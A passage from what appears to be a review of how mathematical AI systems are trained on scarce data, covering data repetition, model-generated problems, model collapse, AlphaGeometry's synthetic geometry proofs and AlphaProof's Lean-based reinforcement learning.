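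With the stock of text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In about a quarter of the comparable runs, repeating the text led to a higher loss than training on it for a single epoch, which the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues does not allow for.

This matters because the stock of research papers is small compared with the size of today's models. One pass through the arXiv papers would give a model with 70 billion parameters 0.2 tokens per parameter, while the main experiments of Chai and Xiong began at 5 tokens per parameter. They also trained their models from scratch, whereas a developer would add research papers to the training of a model already trained on a great deal of other text. Neither team measured the effect of repetition in that case.

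Shao and colleagues took a general model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained a separate copy on each of four collections of mathematical text, for 150 billion tokens per copy. They had to repeat the smaller collections many times to reach that total.

| Collection | Size | Approximate epochs | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | | | 3.0% |
| MathPile, mostly arXiv papers | 8.9 billion tokens | 17 | 3.3% |
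| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion tokens | 11 | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion tokens | 3 | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 billion tokens | 1.2 | 13.6% |

Models that trained on the smaller collections stopped improving early, but the collections also varied in quality. After 50 billion tokens, when Proof-Pile-2 had barely started to repeat, the model that trained on DeepSeek's collection was already ahead.

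### Problems written by models

Developers can also use one model to write problems and solutions for another. In *Skywork-Math*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn the 7,500 training problems from MATH, along with problems from several other collections, into 2.5 million questions with answers. GPT-4 rephrased some problems, for example, and reversed others so that the original answer became one of the given facts. When the researchers fine-tuned ordinary 7-billion-parameter models on this data, the best one scored 51.2 per cent on MATH. This was almost the same as DeepSeekMath's score, without any extra pretraining on mathematical text.

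The gains in score began to level off as Zeng and colleagues generated the first 2.1 million examples, but the model improved again after they had GPT-4 write 400,000 harder problems. Attempts to select only high-quality examples sometimes made results worse, apparently because they removed difficult problems.

One of the hard examples, which the paper prints in full, is to find the function f that satisfies f(x)f(y) − f(xy) = 3(x + y + 2) for all real numbers x and y. The solution finds that f(1) must be −3 or 4, then discards 1, which is neither, and accepts 4. The final answer, f(x) = x + 3, is correct, so a program that compares final answers would not detect that the solution never rules out −3.

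Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, asked whether gains from this kind of data follow a scaling law. Their system, SynthLLM, picks out mathematical web pages and has open models write questions based on them, sometimes by combining ideas from several pages. Open models then write the answers. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on between 100,000 and 7.4 million of these examples and measured the error rate on MATH. It followed this formula:

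error = E + B / (D₀ + D^β)

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. D₀ is what the model had already learned in pretraining, and the formula did not fit without it. For the two larger models, the team fitted the curve to the smaller datasets, and it accurately predicted the error on the largest one.

They then extended the curves far beyond their data. The largest dataset had 4.5 billion tokens, and every row after the first in this table is a projection.

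| Synthetic tokens | MATH score, 3 billion parameters | MATH score, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 10 billion | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

*SynthLLM*, Microsoft Research Asia's summary of its own work, lists as a key finding that performance levels off at 300 billion tokens. That plateau is a projection to 67 times the largest amount of data tested. The projections also show the smaller model outperforming the larger one from 1 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe when both train on the same data.

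Qwen3-8B scores 96.8 per cent on MATH-500, far above the limit of about 83 per cent that the curve gives for a model of this size. It is a different model, trained in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the fit was wrong for SynthLLM. But like the 2021 forecast, the curve describes one method, and a better method can exceed its limit.

### Making the generated problems harder

Since scores on easy problems level off, recent projects have concentrated on generating hard ones. Pei and colleagues started with 558,000 existing problems. To find the hard ones with little computation, they used a model already trained to answer easy problems immediately and reason at length about others. They counted a problem as hard if the model reasoned at length about it, which gave them 192,000 hard problems.

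The hard problems were much better training data than the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.6 per cent across MATH-500 and four contests for strong high-school students when trained on the hard problems, 45.1 per cent when trained on an equal number of easy ones, and 59.2 per cent when trained on all 558,000.

The team then trained another model to write new problems like the hard ones, and had Qwen3-8B solve them. They dropped solutions that were repetitive or too long, along with any problem where the model they planned to train already gave the same answer as Qwen3-8B. Adding the remaining 1.15 million problems to the original 558,000 raised the average score from 59.2 to 65.9 per cent. In a separate test, the team added generated problems in amounts equal to half, one and two times the original data. AIME scores kept rising, but MATH-500 scores did not improve.

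Pei and colleagues did not check whether the generated problems were correct or even solvable. Their filtering removed problems on which two models agreed, which probably increased the share of wrong answers, since an answer is more likely to be right when two models agree on it. Even so, with 192,000 examples, the model averaged 58.4 per cent with the filters and 55.3 per cent without them. Pei and colleagues suggest that a model can learn useful reasoning from a solution whose final answer is wrong.

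Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *MathSmith*, wrote new problems without starting from existing ones. They collected 11,000 concepts and explanations from PlanetMath, an online encyclopedia of mathematics that covers many advanced topics, and used RL to train a generator to write problems that each combine five randomly chosen concepts. A second, larger model solved each problem five times. The generator's reward rose with the length of these solutions, on the assumption that harder problems need longer reasoning. The generator earned a further reward if more than half of the five answers agreed, which suggests that the problem is clear enough to have a definite answer.

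Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 50,000 MathSmith problems raised its average score on two years of the AIME and a set of Olympiad problems from 65.4 to 71.8 per cent. The same number of NuminaMath problems raised it only to 68.2 per cent. The AIME has just 30 problems a year, so these differences depend on few questions. The MathSmith version solved three more of the 2024 problems and two more of the 2025 problems than the original model, and it gained 2.6 percentage points on the larger Olympiad set.

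MathSmith's lead over the other datasets on the Olympiad set widened as the training set grew from 50,000 to 200,000 problems. Larger models also gained more from MathSmith. With 50,000 problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved by 0.8 points and a 32-billion-parameter model by 4.1.

### Training on a model's own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on human text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation, and after several rounds some of the output was nonsense. This is a reason for caution about synthetic data.

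Part of the explanation is that rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in a thousand contains an unusual argument, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them includes the argument, and a model trained only on those texts would then have no example of it. This loss is worrying for mathematics because techniques that only a few papers use are rare in the training text.

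Other researchers found that the damage depends on how developers use the synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models degraded when synthetic text replaced the original human data in each generation, but not when it accumulated alongside that data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that using a verifier to select the better synthetic examples could prevent the decline, even if the verifier made mistakes. Some Lean provers that generate their own formal problems rely on this kind of check.

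The four mathematical experiments don't test for collapse, because each covers only one generation. In each, a model learned from text that other models had written, but did not then write training data for a successor. The models that wrote the text were often stronger than the models trained on it. Pei and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which averaged 68.9 per cent on their tests, to teach a model that averaged 65.9 per cent after training. Data of this kind can pass skill from one model to another. But the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to learn from, and needs another way to tell which of its model's solutions are good.

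### How far beyond competition problems

None of these experiments tested models on research mathematics. Zeng and colleagues, ScaleDiff and MathSmith all used school and competition problems, and SynthLLM based its scaling curves on MATH alone. MathSmith draws its concepts from advanced mathematics, so some of its problems may be at university level, but the tests could not show whether models learned anything at that level from them.

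The experiments with human text used slightly more advanced mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 272 undergraduate problems from courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in subjects such as differential equations and special relativity. They left out problems that asked for a proof, because a program could not grade them. The largest Minerva model solved 17.6 per cent when it answered each problem once, and 30.8 per cent when the researchers took the most common of its repeated answers.

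More web text helped less on these undergraduate problems than on MATH. After pretraining, DeepSeekMath scored 36.2 per cent on MATH, against 33.6 for the largest Minerva, but only 15.4 per cent on the undergraduate set, against Minerva's 17.6. Minerva's advantage on the undergraduate problems could be due to its size, 77 times that of DeepSeekMath, or to arXiv, the source of almost half its added training text.

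Checking only the final answer also becomes less reliable as problems get harder. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62.5-billion-parameter Minerva model's solutions to 100 MATH problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, about 8 per cent contained wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30 per cent at the highest of the five difficulty levels. If developers kept every solution with the right answer as training data, a larger share of the examples on harder problems would contain faulty arguments.

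## AlphaGeometry: training data generated from axioms

Developers can keep faulty arguments out of training data by having a program deduce every step by fixed rules. Google DeepMind took this approach with AlphaGeometry, a system for the geometry problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained it without any problems or solutions written by people (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024).

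AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine is a conventional program that applies geometric rules and algebra to the facts in a problem. When the engine runs out of deductions, the model suggests extra points to add to the diagram. For example, one way to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles is to add the midpoint of its base, which the problem doesn't mention. Mathematicians call this an auxiliary construction. The engine can't introduce new points, so the model has to learn which ones are useful.

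### Turning a random diagram into a problem

A generator program draws a random diagram, one object at a time. It might start with a triangle, then add the foot of a perpendicular, then the midpoint of a side. It builds each new point from existing ones, so the premises can't contradict each other.

The engine then deduces everything it can. It applies rules such as "two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel". It also turns statements about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them together to find further equalities. The engine alternates between the two methods until neither yields anything new, usually within seconds and at most a few minutes.

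Any fact in the resulting list can become the conclusion of a new problem. Suppose the diagram contains an acute triangle ABC and four more points. D is the foot of the perpendicular from B to AC, E is the foot of the perpendicular from C to AB, H is the point where BD and CE cross, and M is the midpoint of AB. The engine's deductions could include these:

| | Fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, E, H and D lie on one circle | right angles at D and E |
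| 2 | B, C, D and E lie on one circle | right angles at D and E |
| 3 | angle HAC = angle HED | fact 1, angles on the same arc |
| 4 | angle CED = angle CBD | fact 2, angles on the same arc |
| 5 | angle HAC = angle CBD | facts 3 and 4, and H lies on CE |
| 6 | AH is perpendicular to BC | fact 5, and AC is perpendicular to BD |
| 7 | AM = MB | M is the midpoint of AB |

In their illustration, Trinh and colleagues take fact 6 as the conclusion. The program works backwards through the reasons for it. Fact 6 depends on fact 5, which depends on facts 3 and 4, which depend on facts 1 and 2, which depend on the premises about D, E and H. None of these steps uses M, so the program drops M.

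The conclusion involves only A, B, C and H. H can also be defined without D and E, as the point for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. The program therefore moves D and E out of the premises and into the proof. In the finished training example, the problem is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, and the solution begins by constructing D and E. A model trained on this example has to predict that construction from the problem alone.

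Some extra points are unnecessary, so the program deletes different combinations of them, reruns the engine each time, and keeps the smallest proof that still works.

DeepMind ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. It produced about 500 million proofs, or 100 million after the team removed duplicates. Only 9 million of these contained an auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps, but only about 0.05 per cent were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the olympiad problems in its test. The data included some well-known theorems but none of the test problems.

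The language model had 151 million parameters, a tenth as many as the largest GPT-2. DeepMind pretrained it on all 100 million proofs and then fine-tuned it on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

### Results and the effect of the amount of data

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems set since 2000, all of which they could express in its geometric language. When the engine failed on a problem, the model suggested a construction and the engine tried again, for up to 16 rounds. The search kept the 512 most promising sequences of constructions in each round.

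*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaGeometry's successor, gives averages for human medallists on the same problems. Contestants can earn part marks, so a score of 4 out of 7 counts as 0.57 of a problem.

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
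| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, later showed that this table understates how well the older methods perform. They solved 21 problems by combining Wu's method with existing symbolic techniques, and 27 by adding AlphaGeometry.

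Trinh and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without fine-tuning, it solved 23 problems. Without pretraining, when the model was trained only on the 9 million proofs with auxiliary constructions, it solved 21. The model apparently learned from the plain deductions what the engine could do unaided, which helped it choose points the engine could use.

They also trained copies of the model on 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the data. With 20 per cent, or about 20 million examples, the system still solved 21 problems. The engine solved 14 alone, so the first fifth of the data added seven problems and the other four-fifths added four. The returns diminished, but a 30-problem test is too small to support a fitted curve. Cutting the search had a similar effect. The system solved 21 problems when it kept 8 lines of attack instead of 512, and 21 when it stopped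 after two rounds.

### What AlphaGeometry 2 added

For AlphaGeometry 2, DeepMind generated about 300 million theorems from random diagrams up to twice as large as those used for the original AlphaGeometry, with proofs up to ten times as long. Half of the new examples had auxiliary constructions, compared with 9 per cent before. DeepMind also extended the geometric language to cover moving points, questions such as "find the angle", and linear equations between angles or distances. The language could then express 88 per cent of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 per cent.

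The new engine was over 300 times faster, partly because the team rewrote its core in a faster programming language. The new language models used the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Several searches ran in parallel and shared the facts they proved.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a larger test, including all 30 from the original test. The first system solved 27 of the 50, and the average gold medallist 40.9. With a single search like the first system's, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 38, 11 more than the first system. Only three of those 11 were among the original 30 problems. The other eight were among the 20 added for the larger test, many of which the first system's language could not express. The richer language therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, but DeepMind changed the data, engine, model and search together, so we can't tell how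 much.

Chervonyi and colleagues also tracked one model's score during training. The engine by itself solves 16 of the 50 problems. The model solved 27 after about 200 million tokens and eventually reached 38 after hundreds of billions. The first 200 million tokens added 11 problems, and adding another 11 took roughly a thousand times as many tokens.

The team trained models with 51 million, 176 million and 3.3 billion parameters. The loss fell with size, even on solutions to real IMO problems, but the 3.3-billion-parameter model and still larger ones solved about as many problems as the two smaller models. Lourie and colleagues found the same mismatch between loss and scores in general language tests.

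More data could not have fixed six of the eight failures, because those problems involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points, which the language can't express. The other two are usually solved with advanced techniques that the engine lacks. They can be proved without those techniques in theory, but the proofs need more steps and more auxiliary points.

### Solving the problems with little or no training data

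In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed the language model. They wrote a faster engine and added auxiliary points at random, trying thousands of combinations for each problem. This method solved 25 of the original 30 problems.

They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, which assumed without proof that three points lay on a line, so they credit it with 24. A symbolic engine guarantees correct training data only if the engine is programmed correctly.

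Duan and colleagues' main method, HAGeo, gives priority to points with a special property, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle already in the diagram. It solved 28 of the 30 problems. Because that set is small and fairly easy, they also assembled 409 olympiad problems rated for difficulty by users of a mathematics platform. The random method and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem.

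| Difficulty (1 to 7) | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

This comparison puts AlphaGeometry at a disadvantage. To fit the time limit on one machine, it kept 16 lines of attack instead of 512, and its engine was more than 20 times slower. When Trinh and colleagues compared ways of adding points using the same engine, the trained model solved 25 problems and hand-written rules solved 18. The model had learned something useful, but a fast engine can make up for lacking that knowledge by trying more points.

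*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a system that solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, or 0.004 per cent of AlphaGeometry 2's total. The system is built on a large language model, and the 13,000 examples don't include the text that model had already trained on. InternGeometry solved both problems that AlphaGeometry 2 had tried and failed to solve.

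These results make it hard to credit AlphaGeometry's success to the quantity of its synthetic data, because the engine accounts for most of the system's performance and developers have found several ways to choose the extra points.

### Why geometry suits this method

AlphaGeometry's engine can list everything that follows from a diagram because the system represents geometry with only a few kinds of statement. The first version had nine, including "these three points lie on a line" and "these two segments are equal", so a diagram with 20 points allows only a finite number of statements.

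The deduction rules also never create a new point, so the engine must eventually stop. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) notes that the rules are Horn clauses, an especially tractable class of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one." A program can also assign coordinates to the points and check whether a statement is true before anyone tries to prove it.

In most of mathematics, such deduction never ends. Arithmetic has a rule that every whole number has a successor, so a program that applies it repeatedly produces 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Ordinary logic also lets a program that has proved P conclude "P or Q" for any statement Q. From 2 + 2 = 4, it could deduce "2 + 2 = 4, or 9 is prime" and endless variations that are true but not worth learning.

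Interesting theorems usually depend on an idea that random deduction is very unlikely to reach. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies together any finite list of primes and adds 1, which gives a number with a prime factor that isn't on the list. A program combining numbers at random is unlikely to form that number and then examine its prime factors.

Making the statements look more complicated doesn't help much. Every square is at least zero, so a program can pick any expression, square it and expand the result. Starting from 3a − 7b + 2, it gets

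9a² + 49b² + 4 − 42ab + 12a − 28b ≥ 0

A student might find this hard to prove, but a model trained on a million such inequalities would mostly learn one trick.

Random deduction produces many trivial facts in geometry too. *GenesisGeo* (2025) describes a similar generator with a filter that selects non-trivial conclusions and a check that removes unnecessary auxiliary points. The waste is acceptable in geometry because the deduction engine is fast and some of the remaining theorems resemble real problems.

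According to Trinh and colleagues, using the method in another field would require a formal description of the field's objects, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine, and a traceback procedure for that engine. They say that combinatorics still lacks mature formal descriptions, and that building a strong engine takes deep knowledge of the field. Even extending the system to geometric inequalities would take a lot of work. Chervonyi and colleagues list several pages of rules that the engine would need for this, but did not include them in AlphaGeometry 2.

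### Attempts with algebraic inequalities

Algebraic inequalities are one of the few other areas where researchers have tried a similar combination of model and engine. *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) presents LIPS, a system that divides proof steps into two types. In a scaling step, a program applies a known lemma, for example to replace 2ab with a² + b², which is at least as large. The program can try every lemma in its collection. A rewriting step puts an expression into an equivalent form. Because there are infinitely many equivalent forms, a language model proposes a few promising ones.

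LIPS did significantly better on three sets of hard inequalities than language models or symbolic methods alone. Its rewriting steps resemble AlphaGeometry's auxiliary constructions, since both require choosing among unlimited options. But LIPS relies on the mathematical intuition a general language model has learned, not on theorems generated from axioms.

*From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) gives the model a larger role. Suppose the problem is to prove that a² + b² + c² is at least ab + bc + ca. The model guesses a way to write the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares:

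a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca = ½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²]

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the inequality follows if the equation is correct, which can be checked with routine algebra. The method handles inequalities with up to ten variables and produces proofs in Lean. It works because a sum of squares is hard to find but easy to check, and it wouldn't help with a theorem about primes. For mathematics in general, DeepMind's AlphaProof starts instead from problems that people have written.

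## AlphaProof: formal problems translated from informal ones

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean and can therefore work in any field that Lean's library covers. It learned from about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language and a model had translated into Lean. AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

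DeepMind modelled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so AlphaZero didn't need people to supply positions. Mathematics has no single starting point from which a program could reach every theorem. Hubert and colleagues therefore needed many varied statements to prove, and people have written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language.

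### Proving as a game

In AlphaProof's game, a position is the list of goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. A move is a Lean tactic, which the model writes as a line of text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or the new list of goals. The game ends when no goals are left or the computing budget runs out.

A move can also introduce a new object, which AlphaGeometry's deduction rules could not do. For example, to prove that some prime is larger than a given number n, a player can enter "let p := minFac (n! + 1)", which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so p is larger than n.

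AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. The proof of "p and q and p" from Lean's tutorial takes five tactics, but its longest branch has three, so it scores −3. Hubert and colleagues preferred this rule to counting every tactic because it encourages the model to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

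Lean checks whether a proof is complete, so a persuasive but faulty argument gets no credit. DeepMind also ran every finished proof through the standard Lean program and confirmed that each relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

### How AlphaProof chooses its moves

A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes a position in the proof as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program uses these outputs to build a tree of positions. At each new position, it draws six tactics from the network, runs them in Lean, discards those that fail and adds the resulting positions to the tree.

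To decide where to search next, the program starts at the original theorem and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

Q is high when the proof looks nearly finished. It is 0.99 raised to one less than the estimated number of remaining steps, so it is 0.96 for 5 steps and 0.83 for 20. N is how many times the search has passed through the position, and n is how many times it chose this tactic there. P comes from the probability that the network gave the tactic, and c is a small number that grows slowly with N. DeepMind flattened P so much that it is close to 1 whether the network rated a tactic at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

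Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times, which makes c about 0.032. A move that looks 5 steps from the end and that the search has already followed 50 times gets a value of 0.967. A move that looks 20 steps from the end but that the search has followed only once gets 0.985, so the search tries it next.

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, but a position in a Lean proof allows unlimited tactics. AlphaProof therefore samples six more tactics for a position whenever the search has returned to it often enough. When a tactic splits a goal, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if that part can't be proved.

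### From one million problems to 80 million statements

DeepMind built its translator from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then wrote explanations for the rest, which gave the team about 7,000 training examples.

The translator next practised on problems for which the team already had a correct Lean version. A version of AlphaProof with limited compute tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one. When it succeeded, the team added the translation to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. This automated a check that would otherwise have needed Lean experts.

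Before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator made one attempt at each of 50 Olympiad problems and 50 problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. A panel of about three experts judged 60 per cent of the Olympiad translations and 64 per cent of the Putnam translations correct.

The team then ran the translator on about a million problems, which ranged from middle-school to Olympiad level, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The translator produced several formal versions of each problem, and the team repeated the process as it improved. Yang and colleagues, writing before the Nature paper came out, put the total at 100 million statements, but Hubert and colleagues give about 80 million, an average of 80 for each original problem.

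Some problems, such as "find all n for which this holds", require finding an answer, but a Lean proof needs a definite claim. For these problems, the team collected plausible answers and had the translator include them in the formal statements.

Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project. A TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for a day. The reinforcement learning that followed, in which AlphaProof learned to solve the problems, took less computing, at about 80,000 TPU-days.

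### Why wrong translations are still useful

If the translator gets only about 60 per cent of competition problems right on the first attempt, millions of the 80 million statements must differ in meaning from the originals. This does little harm, because AlphaProof only needs a precise statement to prove or disprove, even if it doesn't match the original problem.

If the translator turns "the sum of two even numbers is even" into the false claim that an even number plus any number is even, AlphaProof can disprove it with 0 + 1 = 1. Lean checks the disproof as strictly as a proof, and the network can learn from both. Each time AlphaProof attempts a statement in training, the training program randomly assigns it to prove or disprove the statement, with equal probability.

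Some mistranslations are nearly worthless. For instance, if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them and the proof is trivial. The training program limits this waste by rarely repeating statements that AlphaProof always proves and never repeating those it has disproved.

A mistranslation does matter in testing, because a prover can get credit for proving something much easier than the intended theorem. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a widely used test of formal proofs for high-school competition problems, and corrected them before using it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a separate audit that also found systematic differences between the test's Lean statements and the original problems.

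### What people supplied and what AlphaProof found

Before reinforcement learning, DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, passing over the data roughly 50 times. In the experiments on web text, gains from repetition faded well before that point, although DeepMind also hid parts of its training text and used other methods to discourage memorisation. The team then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 proof steps from mathlib.

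During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's search budget for each statement started small and rose by 17 per cent for each recent failure, up to a limit. The training program favoured statements AlphaProof had rarely or never tried and those it solved only some of the time. Statements it kept failing to solve got a tenth of the usual priority.

When AlphaProof found a proof or disproof, the network learned to predict each tactic in it and the number of steps remaining at each point. DeepMind discarded failed attempts, so problems far too hard for the system provide no training signal, as with DeepSeek's method. The problem set must therefore include many that are only slightly too hard.

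| Material | Written by people | Produced by models |
|---|---|---|
| General text and code | about 300 billion tokens | |
| Problems in ordinary language | about 1 million | |
| Problems in Lean | about 3,500 | about 80 million |
| Proof steps in Lean | about 300,000 | a store of up to 60 million |

AlphaProof learned to write Lean from 300,000 steps of human proofs in mathlib, and a tenth of the steps in every training batch continued to come from them. But the developers didn't give it proofs of the million problems, which ordinary fine-tuning would have required. In Yang and colleagues' terms, DeepMind replaced the missing solutions with computing power and a checker, but it still relied on people for the problems.

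### Training on variants of a single problem

AlphaProof can also keep learning while it works on one hard problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model first writes variants of the problem in Lean, imitating 791 example pairs of problems and variants. The examples are based on familiar ways of attacking a problem, such as simplifying it, generalising it, proposing a lemma or finding an analogy. A separate program makes further variants by systematically changing the original problem's assumptions and conclusion.

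The best variants, such as those whose text most resembles the target, become starting points for more. Up to 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of different statements. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these and on the target, trying to prove or disprove each one, until it solves the target or runs out of time.

Rute (2024), writing in the Lean community's online chat, relayed simple examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had given in a podcast. AlphaProof might first try a statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

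The second problem of the 2024 Olympiad shows why this could help. It asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1. An easier variant fixes b at 1, so the two numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. When n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. When n is even, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. It can stay the same only if a + 1 is at most 2, so a must be 1.

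This proof uses remainders on division by a + 1. The key to the original problem is remainders on division by ab + 1, which equals a + 1 when b is 1. A model that has proved many variants of this kind is more likely to try ab + 1 on the full problem.

Test-time training is the part of AlphaProof most relevant to research mathematics. Where nobody can find similar solved problems, it generates similar problems automatically, and AlphaProof solves as many as it can. Some of these variants must be easy enough to solve. A conjecture whose useful special cases are all as hard as the conjecture itself would give AlphaProof nothing to learn from.

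### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof. For each of the four, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers, which always included the correct one. AlphaProof then spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98 per cent for the second, but only 7 per cent for the sixth.

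AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time training. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, a two-time Olympiad gold medallist, marked the proofs and gave each full points, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Students have four and a half hours for every three problems, so AlphaProof would have run out of time under their rules.

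AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Gowers called one of the system's non-obvious constructions very impressive and well beyond what he had thought possible. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blog post that goes through the proofs, is more critical. It describes the proof of the hardest problem as a long grind through cases that establishes almost nothing general about the functions involved. The second problem did require the idea of using ab + 1, but a general language model from OpenAI also solved it informally when given that hint. If this assessment is right, the two unsolved problems were the ones that most needed a new way of looking at the question.

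The two views are compatible because a system can find a clever construction by trying a huge number of moves, and Lean accepts tedious proofs as well as elegant ones. For the question of data scarcity, it matters more that the problems were new and AlphaProof had no solutions to copy.

### Scores and computing power

Three larger tests measure AlphaProof's ability better than six problems do. Formal-IMO contains 258 past Olympiad problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and the Putnam test has 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990. The third is DeepMind's corrected version of miniF2F.

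| System | Computing power per problem | miniF2F | Formal-IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | not given | 88.9% | | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

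The DeepSeek score on miniF2F comes from a different version of the test, so only the Putnam comparison is direct. DeepMind removed training problems that closely resembled the test problems and kept Lean code out of the pretraining text. That text may still have included informal solutions to old competition problems, though it could not have included any for the 2024 Olympiad.

AlphaProof's scores on problems it had not trained on rose throughout the main reinforcement learning phase, and it needed less and less search to reach a given score. The final version solved about 30 per cent of the past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more. In the smaller systems that Yang and colleagues reviewed, gains from this kind of training loop tended to shrink after a few rounds. By the end of AlphaProof's training, only a fraction of its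 80 million statements remained undecided, which suggests that a longer run would have needed new problems.

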